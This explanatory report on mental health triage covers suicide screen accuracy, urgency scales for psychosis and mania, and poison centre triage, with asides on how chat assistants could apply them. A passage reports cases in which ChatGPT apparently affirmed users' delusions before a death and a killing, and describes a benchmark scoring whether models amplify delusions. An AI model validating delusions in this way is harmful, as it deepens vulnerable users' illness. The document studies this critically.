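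A patient who leaves any of the ASQ's four questions unanswered also screens positive, according to *Prediction of Suicide Attempts and Suicide-Related Events Among Adolescents*. The Manchester system's risk limit works on the same principle. The ASQ is also practical on a large scale. *Universal Suicide Screening in the Hospital Setting* describes an American teaching hospital that carried out 76,924 ASQ screenings in one year.

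The *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) of the 988 Lifeline, the US crisis service for calls, texts and online chats, requires counsellors to ask everyone about thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and "Have you taken any action to harm yourself today?" Counsellors can choose their own words, but they should ask within roughly the first five minutes of a call or the first five to seven messages of a chat. They ask early to find out whether it is safe to continue the conversation.

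The counsellor then explores desire to die, intent, capability and "buffers", the things that protect the person. Two definitions govern what is urgent:

- **Attempt in progress:** the person has already done something in order to die, or something that could cause lethal self-harm.
- **Imminent risk:** the counsellor believes that, without action, the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves "in the very near future". Someone may meet this definition by stating both a desire and an intent to die, if they also have the capability to act. A report from a friend or relative can count as such a statement.

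Even when a person is at imminent risk, counsellors must first try to agree on a plan with them, and may send emergency services without consent only as a last resort.

The first definition may fit the sender of the message about pills. If what they took could kill them, the attempt is in progress whether or not they meant to die. The Columbia screen would take longer to identify this, because its question about behaviour comes last and covers the past three months. An assistant should first ask what the user has done today, because they may stop replying at any point.

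The second definition leaves more to judgement. Vibrant Emotional Health, which runs the Lifeline, argues in its *Imminent Risk Data White Paper* (2024) that more focused definitions and better data could make responses more consistent. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016) traces the criteria to the interpersonal theory of suicide, which explains suicide as a combination of desire and an acquired capability to act. However, the theory has not noticeably improved prediction. In *Suicide risk assessment*, Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026) report that meta-analyses of the theory found only small effects, though in the expected direction.

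### What the screens detect

There is less evidence on whether two raters would give the same person the same grade. Teismann and colleagues describe agreement on suicide risk as moderate at best, and the trials behind the Columbia scale were not designed to measure it. Weilnhammer and colleagues found a kappa of 0.50 on psychiatric vignettes, which is a reasonable guide to the agreement a service can expect.

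Published sensitivities for these screens range from 41% to 100%, mostly because researchers tested them against different criteria. The Columbia scale scored 100% for identifying past attempts, and the ASQ scored 100% in a validation study of adult hospital patients. Both figures are for detecting problems that already existed on the day of the test. In the table, the ASQ data come from *Prediction of Suicide Attempts and Suicide-Related Events Among Adolescents*, the data for the Korean version of the Columbia scale from *A Review of Suicide Risk Assessment Tools and Their Measured Psychometric Properties*, and the Stockholm data from Bjureberg and colleagues.

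| Screen and group | What it had to detect | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ, development study | Serious suicidal thoughts on a longer questionnaire | 97% | 88% |
| ASQ, aged 8 to 18 | Return to the emergency department for a suicide-related event | 77% | 85% |
| ASQ, same department, everyone screened | The same | 67% | 84% |
| Columbia, Korean version | Suicide attempts | 59% | 80% |
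| Columbia, Stockholm | Suicide within a week | 57% | 76% |
| Columbia, Stockholm | Suicide within a year | 41% | 76% |

In the Stockholm study, a positive screen meant thoughts about how to attempt suicide, or anything more serious. The one-week sensitivity is based on 13 deaths, seven of them in patients who screened positive, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 77%. Clinics also differ in what they count as positive. *Suicide Screening Tools for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* notes that most studies of the Columbia screen counted any recent suicidal thoughts, but one did not count a wish to be dead.

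The questions work well for finding people who are suicidal now and willing to say so, but much less well for predicting who will attempt suicide or die.

### Why the forecasts fail

*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) pooled 365 studies that followed people over time. These studies gave 3,428 estimates of how well a characteristic predicted suicidal thoughts or behaviour. In a summary for fellow psychologists, Franklin and Ribeiro write that hundreds of characteristics predict these outcomes, but only slightly better than random guessing. They found that prediction had not improved over 50 years.

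Clinicians don't judge risk from a single characteristic. *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) therefore included only studies that combined two or more factors to define a high-risk group. The 37 studies covered 315,309 patients, of whom 3,114 died by suicide. Over about five years, 5.5% of high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the others. Sensitivity was 56% and specificity was 79%.

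The difference between the groups is real, but about 95% of the high-risk patients did not die by suicide, and 44% of the deaths were in the lower-risk groups. These averages are also uncertain, because results varied enormously between studies and there were signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. But extra care may have prevented some suicides among the high-risk patients, which would make the grades look less accurate than they were.

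Clinical judgement does no better. Teismann and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Woodford and colleagues of how well clinicians predicted self-injury after patients left hospital. Clinicians had judged 70% of the patients who later injured themselves not to be at risk, and about 80% of those they rated high-risk did not injure themselves. Bjureberg and colleagues hold that no available assessment predicts well enough, and cite several reviews in support, including a meta-analysis of risk scales by Carter and colleagues. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used* summarises research in which most scales used after self-harm did no better than clinicians' or patients' own ratings, and some did considerably worse.

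Just over half of the suicides in the pooled figures from Large and colleagues were in high-risk groups, so those figures don't support the common criticism that most suicides happen among people whom nobody graded as high-risk. The share seems smaller in routine practice. According to NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide*, guidance for mental health staff, about five people a day die by suicide in the UK while in contact with mental health services, and staff had rated four of those five as low or no risk at their last contact.

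The 80% figure alone can't establish NHS England's conclusion that grading doesn't work, because it leaves out how many patients received each grade. Suppose staff rated 95% of all patients as low or no risk. The other 5% would then account for 20% of the deaths, and their death rate would be nearly five times that of the lower-risk group. The grade would help identify patients at higher risk, but a service that helped only the 5% would still miss four in five of the patients who died.

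### Shorter forecasts produce more false alarms

Suicide is rare even among psychiatric patients, and this limits any forecast. The number of false alarms for each correct prediction is

[(1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)] / (sensitivity × base rate)

Teismann and colleagues applied the sensitivity (56%) and specificity (79%) from Large and colleagues to patients who had just left a psychiatric hospital, one of the highest-risk groups. About 0.484% of these patients die by suicide within a year, which gives (0.21 × 0.99516) / (0.56 × 0.00484) ≈ 77 false alarms for each correct prediction. Over shorter periods, fewer patients die by suicide, so the ratio is higher.

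| Period after discharge | Share who die by suicide | False alarms per correct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.48% | 77 |
| 3 months | 0.28% | 135 |
| 1 month | 0.17% | 220 |
| 1 week | 0.06% | 660 |
| 1 day | 0.008% | 4,600 |

These ratios come from a model that assumes the grades are equally accurate over every period. In Stockholm, the Columbia screen was somewhat better at identifying patients who died within a week than those who died within a year, but the difference in accuracy mattered little in practice. Among the 3,776 patients with complete answers who screened positive, seven died by suicide within a week, or about one in 540. Bjureberg and colleagues point out that even if a screen had 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, only 1.3% of the patients it flagged would have died by suicide within a week.

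Most of an assistant's users are not psychiatric patients, so their base rate is lower still. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* pooled 29 studies that followed people for an average of nine years. Among people who had reported suicidal thoughts, 3.9% died by suicide in the psychiatric groups and 0.3% in the non-psychiatric groups. An assistant that labelled every user with suicidal thoughts as likely to die by suicide would almost always be wrong.

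### What NICE rules out

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes clinical guidelines for England. Its 2022 guideline on self-harm tells staff not to use risk tools and scales "to predict future suicide or repetition of self-harm" or to decide "who should and should not be offered treatment or who should be discharged". It also tells them not to use "global risk stratification into low, medium or high risk" for either purpose.

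The guideline covers "children, young people and adults who have self-harmed", and defines self-harm as intentional self-poisoning or injury, whatever the purpose. Its recommendations apply in clinics and also in schools, charities and the criminal justice system. They do not directly cover people who have suicidal thoughts but have never acted on them. NHS England's 2025 guidance covers many of these people, because it tells all mental health practitioners in England to stop predicting and grading risk. It does not address chatbots or other services outside mental health care.

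Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention* that NICE's evidence review included very few studies and that its recommendations are too definite for so little evidence. Their criticism of the process has some merit, but the larger meta-analyses also support NICE's recommendations. A forecast good enough to decide who gets treatment would require a far more accurate scale or a much higher base rate.

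NICE rejects using grades to forecast risk or ration care, but it still expects people to judge urgency. In the same guideline, it tells triage staff in emergency departments to establish, as soon as possible, how urgently an injury needs treatment, how distressed the person is and "whether there is immediate concern about the person's safety". It gives a similar list to teachers and other non-clinicians, whom it also expects to judge whether someone needs help now.

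### Does asking about tonight avoid the problem?

Defenders of suicide questions reply that if someone intends to die, has a plan and can carry it out, those facts justify action tonight, without a forecast of what will happen over the next year. Teismann and colleagues call this the severity-based approach and compare it to the treatment of chest pain, where doctors respond to how serious the symptoms are without first estimating who will die. The 58-year-old with heavy chest pain was assigned to level 2 on this basis.

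The reply is most convincing when someone has already self-harmed or attempted suicide. The danger is then physical and immediate, and the important questions are those a triage nurse would ask anyone, such as whether the person is awake and breathing normally.

It is weaker for intent and plans. The Lifeline's definition of imminent risk requires the counsellor to believe that serious harm is likely very soon, which is a forecast. Forecasts over a few hours produce the most false alarms. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* expresses doubt that asking patients about suicidal ideas, plans and actions reduces the uncertainty by much.

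The ratio of 4,600 false alarms to one correct prediction probably exaggerates the difficulty, because it applies to everyone who leaves a psychiatric hospital, sorted by factors such as diagnosis and past attempts. People who say they intend to die tonight and have the means at hand are a far smaller group. Their suicide rate must be higher, but how much higher is unknown. Large and colleagues found no studies that counted suicides over less than a month. The Stockholm study did count them, but its screen asked about thoughts over the past month, not that evening. There are also reasons to act besides preventing deaths. Non-fatal attempts are more common, and a person in severe distress needs help even if they would have survived without it.

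How certain clinicians need to be about a patient's risk depends on what they will do in response. Bjureberg and colleagues would use a positive screen to choose who gets a fuller assessment, a safety plan or a follow-up call, where a false alarm does little harm, but not to admit everyone who screens positive to hospital. Teismann and colleagues warn that forcing treatment on someone because they seem severely suicidal raises much the same ethical problem as forcing it because of a risk grade.

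Some evidence suggests that the approach helps. A mental health service on Australia's Gold Coast replaced risk grades with an assessment of severity and needs, and the change was associated with 35% fewer repeat presentations for suicide attempts. The service changed several things at once, so the new assessment alone may not explain the reduction. Stronger evidence supports safety plans, which a patient and clinician write together. A service can offer one to everybody who reports suicidal thoughts without predicting who will use it.

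Reassuring answers can miss people at risk. Teismann and colleagues report that 50% to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour do not tell others about them, and that 11% to 17% of people who attempted suicide reported no suicidal thoughts or plan beforehand. NHS England warns that suicidal impulses can change within minutes and advises staff not to take a denial at face value. In Stockholm, six of the 13 patients who died within a week had scored below the screening cut-off.

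If a user says that they have a plan and intend to carry it out tonight, an assistant has good reason to treat the conversation as urgent. A denial means only that this particular reason is absent, so it should not cancel the concern raised by a farewell message ten minutes earlier.

### The trouble with "low risk"

"Low risk" can mean that someone has reported no intent or plan, that they are unlikely to die by suicide this year, or that they can manage without help. A clinician's questions can establish only the first. The second is true of almost everyone, including 99% of the Stockholm patients who screened positive. The third doesn't follow from either of the others, and it is the dangerous one to assume, because services tend to do little for people they have graded as low-risk.

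NHS England advises staff to avoid labels such as "low risk" and to tell colleagues how concerned they are and over what period, as in "I'm very concerned about their safety today". Assistants could follow the same rule. An entry such as "suicidal thoughts this week, no plan reported, no action today, ask again tonight" lets a human reviewer check the details and see when they will be out of date. An entry of "low risk" allows neither, and if the assistant keeps it for the next conversation, it could make a new warning look less serious than it is.

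## How do mental health services judge the urgency of psychosis and mania?

Asking about suicide works when people are able and willing to describe their state of mind. Many people in a psychotic or manic episode don't think anything is wrong with them, which clinicians call a lack of insight. Clinicians therefore judge urgency more by how the person is behaving, how fast things are changing and who is around to help.

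Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, usually through delusions, hallucinations or both. A delusion is a false belief that a person holds with complete conviction, even against strong evidence, and that others from the same background don't share. A hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, such as a voice in an empty room. Mania is a period of unusually elated or irritable mood with far more energy than normal. People in a manic episode may sleep two or three hours a night without feeling tired, talk faster than others can follow and spend money they don't have. In severe mania they may also have delusions, often about special powers or a mission.

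### The UK scale

Mental health services do most of their triage by telephone. The guidelines for the *Statewide mental health triage scale* (2010) in Victoria, Australia, are therefore written for clinicians who may not be able to see the person. The *UK Mental Health Triage Scale* (2017), which Sands, Elsom and colleagues developed, has seven levels similar to Victoria's. A clinician chooses the level by matching the case to a list of typical presentations, and the level sets the response time.

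| Level | Response | Typical presentations |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ambulance, police or fire service at once | Overdose, suicide attempt, violence, possession of a weapon |
| B | Within 4 hours | Suicidal thoughts or risk to others with a clear plan or means; very high-risk behaviour linked to disturbed thinking or perception |
| C | Within 24 hours | Suicidal thoughts without a plan; rapidly increasing psychosis or severe mood disorder; high-risk behaviour linked to disturbed thinking or perception |
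| D | Within 72 hours | Early psychosis or lack of insight; significant distress from severe mental illness, without suicidal thoughts |
| E | Within 4 weeks | Stable, but needs a specialist assessment |
| F | Referral to another service | Problems that a service outside mental health could handle better |
| G | Advice, or a request for more information | Questions from patients or carers; first reports that lack detail |

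Psychotic symptoms can put someone at level B, C or D, depending on what the person is doing and how fast the symptoms are getting worse. Good support can also lower the urgency. The scale places people at moderate risk in level E if they have stabilising factors around them, and a lack of capable supporters is a reason for level C.

Several of the level descriptions use grades of risk, such as "high risk of harm to self or others". NHS England has since told staff to stop using such grades. An assistant could borrow the presentations and response times without them.

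### Danger, support and cooperation

The Crisis Triage Rating Scale is shorter. Clinical staff at a medical centre in Westchester, New York, created it, and their mobile crisis team began using it in 1982, according to the Center for Technology in Government. A clinician rates three things from one to five, with lower scores meaning greater urgency. The wording below condenses the version in WA Health's *Triage to Discharge Mental Health Framework for SSCD*, a manual for services in Western Australia, where clinicians may also rate patients by telephone.

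| | 1 point | 3 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Suicidal or homicidal ideas, or a serious attempt; unpredictable and violent | Ambivalent about such ideas; doubtful impulse control | No such ideas, and no history of violence or impulsive behaviour |
| Support | Nobody, and agencies cannot help immediately | Support may exist but is hard to mobilise | Family, friends or others are able and willing to help |
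| Cooperation | Refuses or is unable to cooperate | Passively accepts help | Actively seeks treatment |

The clinician adds the three ratings. In Western Australia, a total of 3 to 9 means an immediate response by police, an ambulance or another service. A total of 10 means someone should see the person within 2 hours, 11 within 12 hours, 12 or 13 within 48 hours, and 14 or 15 within two weeks.

Suppose two men both believe that a neighbour is sending rays through the wall, and neither is thinking of hurting anyone. One lives with a brother who will drive him to a clinic, and he goes along with the plan. He scores 5 + 5 + 3 = 13, so he can wait two days. The other has nobody to help him and refuses to talk, so he scores 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 and qualifies for an immediate response.

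Because the ratings are added, someone who has just made a serious suicide attempt but has a devoted family and wants treatment scores 1 + 5 + 5 = 11, which allows 12 hours for a response. A clinician would presumably override this, since WA Health lists overdose as an example for the most urgent category and lets staff change the result if they record why. Adding the ratings makes more sense for the scale's original purpose, which was to separate patients who need a hospital bed from those a crisis team can treat at home. An assistant should ask about all three subjects, but the most serious answer should decide the level, as it does in the Manchester system and the Columbia screen. This is safer because good support then can't cancel an immediate danger.

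### Do clinicians agree?

Agreement on the UK scale looks very good. In its reliability study, 66 triage clinicians from England and Wales rated 21 scenarios based on real cases. The intraclass correlation for a single clinician, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between cases rather than between raters, was 0.86. The study also reports 0.997, but that is the reliability of the average of all 66 clinicians' ratings, and only one clinician rates each caller. Even 0.86 may overstate agreement, because if the scenarios ranged from overdoses to requests for information, as the scale's levels do, easy cases could account for much of it.

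Studies of the Crisis Triage Rating Scale have used small numbers of real patients. In *The Chinese Mandarin Version of the Crisis Triage Rating Scale* (Ting, Lan and colleagues, 2021), two psychiatrists rated each of 28 patients in Taiwan. The intraclass correlation for the total score was 0.75, and kappa was 0.63 for danger, 0.54 for support and 0.70 for cooperation. A one-point difference can matter, because a total of 10 allows a 2-hour wait and a total of 11 allows 12 hours. In the full sample of 302 patients, the score identified about three-quarters of those whom psychiatrists wanted to admit or observe. But the same psychiatrists completed the scale and made the recommendations, so this result partly measures how consistent each psychiatrist was.

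The results for the Australasian emergency scale are weaker. In *Interrater reliability of the Australasian Triage Scale for mental health patients* (2009), Creaton, Liew and colleagues showed 90 triage nurses videos of simulated patients. Agreement ranged from 53% to 66% depending on the case. Nurses chose more urgent levels, and agreed less, when the researchers told them the department was busy.

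Mental health descriptors for each urgency level should help nurses agree, but their agreement was disappointing in a recent test on children. Foster, Grupp-Phelan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Validity of the Australian Mental Health Triage Scale*, gave nurses at two American children's hospitals ten minutes of online training, then asked pairs of them to rate the same patients independently. The intraclass correlation over 221 visits was 0.48. It was 0.70 when both nurses had more than seven years of triage experience and 0.40 when neither had. About three-quarters of the children screened positive for suicide risk, so the study is weak evidence about psychosis in particular.

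The Australian descriptors separated the children better than the Emergency Severity Index. With the descriptors, 27% of visits were level 2 and 43% were level 3, while the index placed 94% at level 2. If a rule treats every possible danger to self or others as high-risk, as the American index does, a service cannot use it to decide which of these children to see first.

### A strange belief does not settle the level

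The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Mental Health Triage Tool* (2024) lists "hallucinations/delusions/paranoia" at both level 2, which has a waiting limit of 10 minutes, and level 3, which has a limit of 30 minutes. Level 2 also covers patients who are extremely agitated, aggressive or unable to wait safely. A known patient with long-standing psychotic symptoms and no acute distress can be at level 5, which has a limit of two hours.

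Adeosun, Adegbohun and colleagues (2014) found a similar pattern in *Urgent and Nonurgent Presentations to a Psychiatric Emergency Service in Nigeria*, which used the Crisis Triage Rating Scale on 700 patients at a psychiatric hospital in Lagos. Delusions or hallucinations were among the complaints of 85% of urgent patients and 40% of non-urgent ones. Of the 407 patients with these complaints, 42% were non-urgent. A diagnosis of schizophrenia or a related disorder was even less informative, since 47% of each group had one.

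Other facts separated the groups better.

| Adeosun and colleagues' patients | Urgent | Non-urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions or hallucinations | 85% | 40% |
| Insomnia | 47% | 35% |
| Refusing to eat | 17% | 2% |
| Aggressive behaviour | 56% | 0% |

The figure for aggression is partly circular, because dangerous behaviour lowers the score that defined urgency. Refusing food isn't part of the scale. Patients who had dropped out of outpatient care were also more often urgent (59%, compared with 19% of the others).

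Voices that give orders are among the most urgent signs. The Australian tool assigns level 1 to a patient who reports hearing commands to harm themselves or someone else and cannot resist them. A clinician therefore needs to know what the voice says and whether the person feels able to disobey. Someone who began hearing orders this morning and is frightened of obeying them is a more urgent case than someone who has heard the same muttering for ten years and ignores it.

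People can also be in danger without wanting to come to harm. A woman who thinks her food is poisoned may stop eating or stop taking her insulin. A man who believes he cannot be injured may walk into traffic. Both could truthfully answer "no" to every question on a suicide screen, so a service that relies on one would miss them.

"Are you sleeping badly?" is too vague a question, since insomnia was common in both groups in Lagos. Going several nights with almost no sleep and not feeling tired is much more specific to mania. Lack of sleep can also make both mania and psychosis worse. An assistant may have some evidence of sleeplessness if a user has been writing through four nights in a row, but night-shift workers may do the same.

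Urgency also depends on how quickly symptoms change. The UK scale sets a maximum response time of 72 hours for early psychosis and 24 hours for rapidly increasing symptoms. A change over hours is even more worrying because it often has a physical cause.

All three scales cover harm to others, but none mentions the patient's children. This is a serious gap for an assistant because it can't see who else is in the room. Psychosis after childbirth usually begins within about two weeks of the birth and can worsen within hours, and clinicians treat it as an emergency. If a user who gave birth ten days ago writes that her baby has been swapped for another, the baby's safety is as urgent as hers. A small child or frail parent in a user's care may also be at risk, even if the user's belief has nothing to do with them.

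### Physical causes come first

Infections, low blood sugar, head injuries, brain inflammation, drugs, alcohol and some medicines can all cause hallucinations or delusions. Some of these can kill within hours, so a mental health team that arrives three days later without a laboratory would find them too late. Delirium, a sudden and fluctuating confusion caused by physical illness, is especially easy to mistake for psychosis.

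Psychiatrists in Mexico City built this order into a triage instrument. In *Validity and reliability of a novel Color-Risk Psychiatric Triage*, Molina-López, Cruz-Islas and colleagues (2016) ranked 32 conditions from most to least risky, with delirium and other medical emergencies at the top. The clinician works down the list and stops at the first match. The psychiatrists criticise the Crisis Triage Rating Scale for leaving out acute medical conditions and for requiring details about family support that suspicious or agitated patients often won't give.

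Only 55 of the 7,631 cases (0.7%) were medical emergencies, but 52 of those 55 patients needed an urgent transfer to another hospital. Medical emergencies would probably make up a larger share elsewhere, since most people who choose to go to a psychiatric hospital have already decided their problem is psychiatric. In a smaller test with 158 patients, two raters agreed closely on the condition (kappa 0.89) but poorly on the colour that stood for its urgency (0.28). Neighbouring colours shared some conditions, so staff evidently didn't always read the colour off the list. A fixed link between condition and urgency level, like the one on Manchester's charts, would have removed most of the disagreement over colour.

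A case from Seattle shows that a physical cause can be easy to miss. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he believed that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and at first reported taking no medicines or supplements. His vital signs and physical examination were normal, according to the extract in El.kz's *Case of bromism influenced by use of AI* (2025). However, his blood tests showed abnormalities, including a chloride level of 126 mmol/L (normal range 98 to 108).

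He was being poisoned by sodium bromide, not by his neighbour. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that he had bought it online and used it in place of table salt for three months. He wanted to cut chloride out of his diet and said he had consulted ChatGPT about it. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause paranoia and hallucinations, and many laboratory machines register it as chloride. His doctors held him involuntarily on a psychiatric ward and recognised that his blood results pointed to bromide only after they learned about the salt, according to Psychiatric Times (2025).

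BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* notes that the doctors could not verify what ChatGPT had told him, so the case is weak evidence about the quality of the advice but better evidence about triage. On the UK scale, a calm man with a new belief about his neighbour would fit "early symptoms of psychosis" and could wait 72 hours for a mental health assessment. The decisive fact was a change in diet that he did not think to mention. An assistant can ask about new medicines, supplements and diets as easily as a doctor can, and if it keeps earlier conversations, they may already mention such a change.

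A first episode at 60 is unusual, which gave the doctors a reason to look further. They might have looked less hard if his record had listed schizophrenia. Diagnostic overshadowing is the tendency to attribute a new physical problem to a patient's existing psychiatric diagnosis. A nurse may mistake sudden confusion caused by an infection for a relapse, or treat a complaint of stomach pain as part of a delusion.

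WA Health cites research in which people with a mental illness were 2.5 times as likely as the general population to die of a preventable physical illness. Overshadowing is only one possible reason, since antipsychotic medicines also raise the risk of diabetes and heart disease, and many patients have poor access to care. Still, the figure is a reason to take physical symptoms more seriously when someone has a psychiatric diagnosis. If an assistant has a note from an earlier chat that a user has bipolar disorder, chest pain should lead to the same questions and urgency level as for anyone else.

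### How delusions appear in a chat

People who lack insight tend to write about the subject of their belief and rarely write "I think I'm psychotic". Someone who thinks his neighbour is poisoning him may ask which home kit detects arsenic in tap water, how to seal a window against gas, or what evidence the police require. Each question has an ordinary answer, and a few people who ask about arsenic do have contaminated water. An assistant that answers only the question has treated the matter as non-urgent and may have given the person another reason to hold the belief.

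Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argue that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. Two users may write almost the same words while one is calm and the other highly agitated. The psychiatrists among them add that some of their highest-risk patients say the least, while others with bizarre and disorganised thoughts pose no risk to anyone. This partly supports the decision by Bolpagni's panel to leave psychosis off its list for chatbots. However, an assistant that cannot tell whether a belief is delusional can still find out whether the user has slept, is eating, is alone with a baby or intends to confront a neighbour tonight, and those answers determine the urgency either way.

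The other difficulty is that an assistant may agree with the delusion. A friend who hears about the poisoned water will probably look doubtful and may mention it to the family, whereas an assistant can supply fluent arguments for the belief at any hour, for weeks. Morrin and colleagues describe Psychosis-bench, a test that runs models through 12-turn conversations and scores whether each reply grounds the user, perpetuates the delusion or amplifies it. Models differed, and some confirmed delusions. Because such tests use simulated users, they can't show how a chatbot's replies affect real ones.

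### Case reports and causation

Morrin and colleagues' article is a viewpoint, and its evidence of harm to people with delusions consists mainly of individual cases from public reports. In one, ChatGPT claimed to be a woman whom OpenAI had killed and told a 25-year-old man with diagnoses of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder that he should be angry. He later provoked police into killing him. In another, a 56-year-old man killed his mother and then himself after months of conversations in which ChatGPT appeared several times to endorse his belief that she had poisoned him.

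These cases show that chatbots have affirmed delusions in people who later died or killed someone. It is much harder to say whether the outcome would have been different without the chatbot. The first man was already ill, and someone who is becoming manic or psychotic may well start writing to a chatbot for hours because of the illness. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a patient with new-onset psychosis during chatbot use, but say it remains unclear how far such reports reflect new illness or the worsening of an existing one.

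Chance alone would also produce many cases. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 adults develop psychosis for the first time each year, and 500 million adults use assistants. About 100,000 users would then develop psychosis each year even if assistants had no effect, and many of them would have striking transcripts. To detect an effect, researchers would need to compare the rate among users, or among heavy users, with the rate among similar people who don't use assistants.

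An effect seems plausible because experiments have found that arguments written by language models measurably shift people's opinions. Morrin and colleagues caution, however, that a change of political view is not the same as a slide into delusion. They propose that clinicians report suspected episodes and that consenting patients donate their transcripts, which researchers could link to hospital admissions and medication changes. They would also ask users, after short conversations, how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against the belief and how strong their urge to continue is, and then record how they sleep that night.

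## How is urgency judged when someone is intoxicated, in withdrawal or poisoned?

The man in Seattle whose poisoning looked like psychosis had been swallowing bromide for three months without suspecting it was poisoning him. Most people who contact a poison centre, however, know or can guess what was taken and roughly when. Poison centres are telephone services where pharmacists, doctors and other trained staff advise the public and clinicians about harmful substances. The 55 centres in the United States handled nearly 2.1 million human exposures in 2024, according to National Capital Poison Center's *National poison center statistics, 2024*. An exposure is any contact with a substance, whether or not the person falls ill.

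### The questions at a poison centre

Some callers need an ambulance before they need an adviser. In *Management of pharmaceutical and recreational drug poisoning* (2020), a French guideline, Mégarbane, Oberlin and colleagues suggest sending a medical team whenever the brain, circulation or breathing is failing. For everyone else, the adviser needs six facts:

1. **What the person took.** The exact product matters, because similar packets can hold different ingredients.
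2. **How much.** The adviser compares the amount with what could be toxic.
3. **When.** The answer shows whether the worst effects are still to come and whether treatment can still prevent them.
4. **Who took it.** Age, weight, pregnancy and existing illness all change how much a person can tolerate.
5. **Whether it was on purpose.** Someone who meant to harm themselves may be unsafe at home even if the substance is harmless, and may understate the amount.
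6. **What symptoms there are now.**

People who feel equally well after swallowing something can need different levels of care. If a toddler has licked some washing-up liquid and is playing normally, the adviser tells the parents to watch him at home and explains what should make them call back. A man with heart disease who has taken his evening tablet twice by mistake and feels well could stay at home or go to hospital, depending on the medicine, the strength and his other illnesses. A student who has taken a large number of painkillers on purpose needs to go to hospital now, even if she feels fine.

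Calls to the Belgian poison centre show the same pattern. *Hospital referrals of patients with acute poisoning by the Belgian Poison Centre* (Descamps, Vandijck and colleagues) examined 5,476 calls from the first half of 2018 in which staff recommended hospital, either outright or only if things got worse.

| Advice | Share of these calls | No symptoms reported | Intentional self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
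| Stay home, go to hospital if symptoms appear or worsen | 43% | 69% | 5% |
| Go to hospital | 49% | 43% | 39% |
| Go to hospital urgently | 8% | 36% | 54% |

More than a third of the patients whom staff sent to hospital urgently had no reported symptoms. Whether the exposure was intentional separated the groups more sharply than symptoms did. The centre could not find out what happened to these patients, so its figures can be used to describe how staff judge urgency but not to check whether they were right. However, American data from 2024 support the weight staff gave to intent, as 7.6% of intentional exposures ended in major harm or death, compared with 0.3% of unintentional ones.

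### Is it safe to keep callers at home?

Poison centres manage most exposures where they happen. American centres did so for 67% of exposures, and *Patterns of poisoning exposure at different ages* gives almost the same figure for Australia in 2015. Less specialised staff would be more cautious. *A Survey of Primary Care Offices* (Austin, Brooks and colleagues, 2012) asked 100 American doctors' offices how they would handle three typical poisoning calls if no poison centre existed. The offices would have sent 82.5% of the calls to an ambulance service or emergency department.

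The most detailed evidence on home care comes from *webPOISONCONTROL* (Litovitz, Benson and Smolinske, 2016), which describes an online tool that sorts poisonings without a human adviser. At that time, the tool first turned away users who had symptoms, were suicidal or pregnant, had a serious illness or had swallowed more than one substance. It then asked the remaining users about the product, the amount and the time. This order makes sense for software because the users it turned away need a person's judgement whatever the product is.

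The tool sent 73% of 9,256 cases home, advised 25% to call a poison centre and sent 2% to an emergency department. Users later reported outcomes for 2,118 of the 6,787 people sent home. None of those 2,118 had died or suffered major harm, 1.4% had moderate effects, and two went into hospital.

With no serious harm seen in 2,118 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 700 (3/2,118). That limit assumes that the people who reported back were typical, but 69% of those sent home gave no follow-up information, and someone who became seriously ill might not have answered a follow-up email. Telephone centres follow up a similar share of comparable cases, so their safety record has the same gap. Toxicologists checked every case and found that the tool had applied its rules correctly each time, but they could not check whether users had entered the right amount. The researchers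 work for the centre that owns the tool or for a partner of the project. The results apply only to the low-risk group that the tool accepted.

A newer comparison suggests that online tools err towards caution. Chary, Reid and Litovitz (2026), in *How Well do Online Triage Systems Agree with a Poison Control Call*, entered 800 low-risk cases from a poison centre into two tools, webPOISONCONTROL and PoisonHelp. Staff at the centre had sent 93% of the patients home. webPOISONCONTROL would have sent 62% home and PoisonHelp 17%. Agreement with the centre's decisions, measured by kappa, was 0.22 for webPOISONCONTROL and 0.03 for PoisonHelp.

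The low kappas are weak evidence that the tools are dangerous. Both tools can answer "call a poison centre", which the centre itself never needs to advise, so every such answer counted as a disagreement. Of the 60 patients whom the centre sent to hospital, webPOISONCONTROL sent three home and PoisonHelp sent one home. On review, the researchers judged that the centre had over-triaged two of webPOISONCONTROL's three and that the third needed only a non-urgent psychiatric assessment. The tools' caution does lead to many extra calls. An assistant that referred every question about a double dose to a poison centre would be safe in the same way, but it would give users little more than a phone number.

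### Urgency follows the time left for treatment

A triage nurse can judge how urgently a patient struggling to breathe needs care by observing them. Poisoning is harder to judge this way because the damage may come long after the person swallowed the substance.

Mégarbane and colleagues distinguish functional poisons from organ-damaging ones. A functional poison disturbs an organ while the poison is present. A sedative, for example, makes someone drowsy according to how much has reached the brain, and the person recovers as the body clears the drug, provided they keep breathing. The patient's appearance is therefore informative, though someone still absorbing the drug will get worse. An organ-damaging poison injures tissue, and the injury can continue after the poison has gone.

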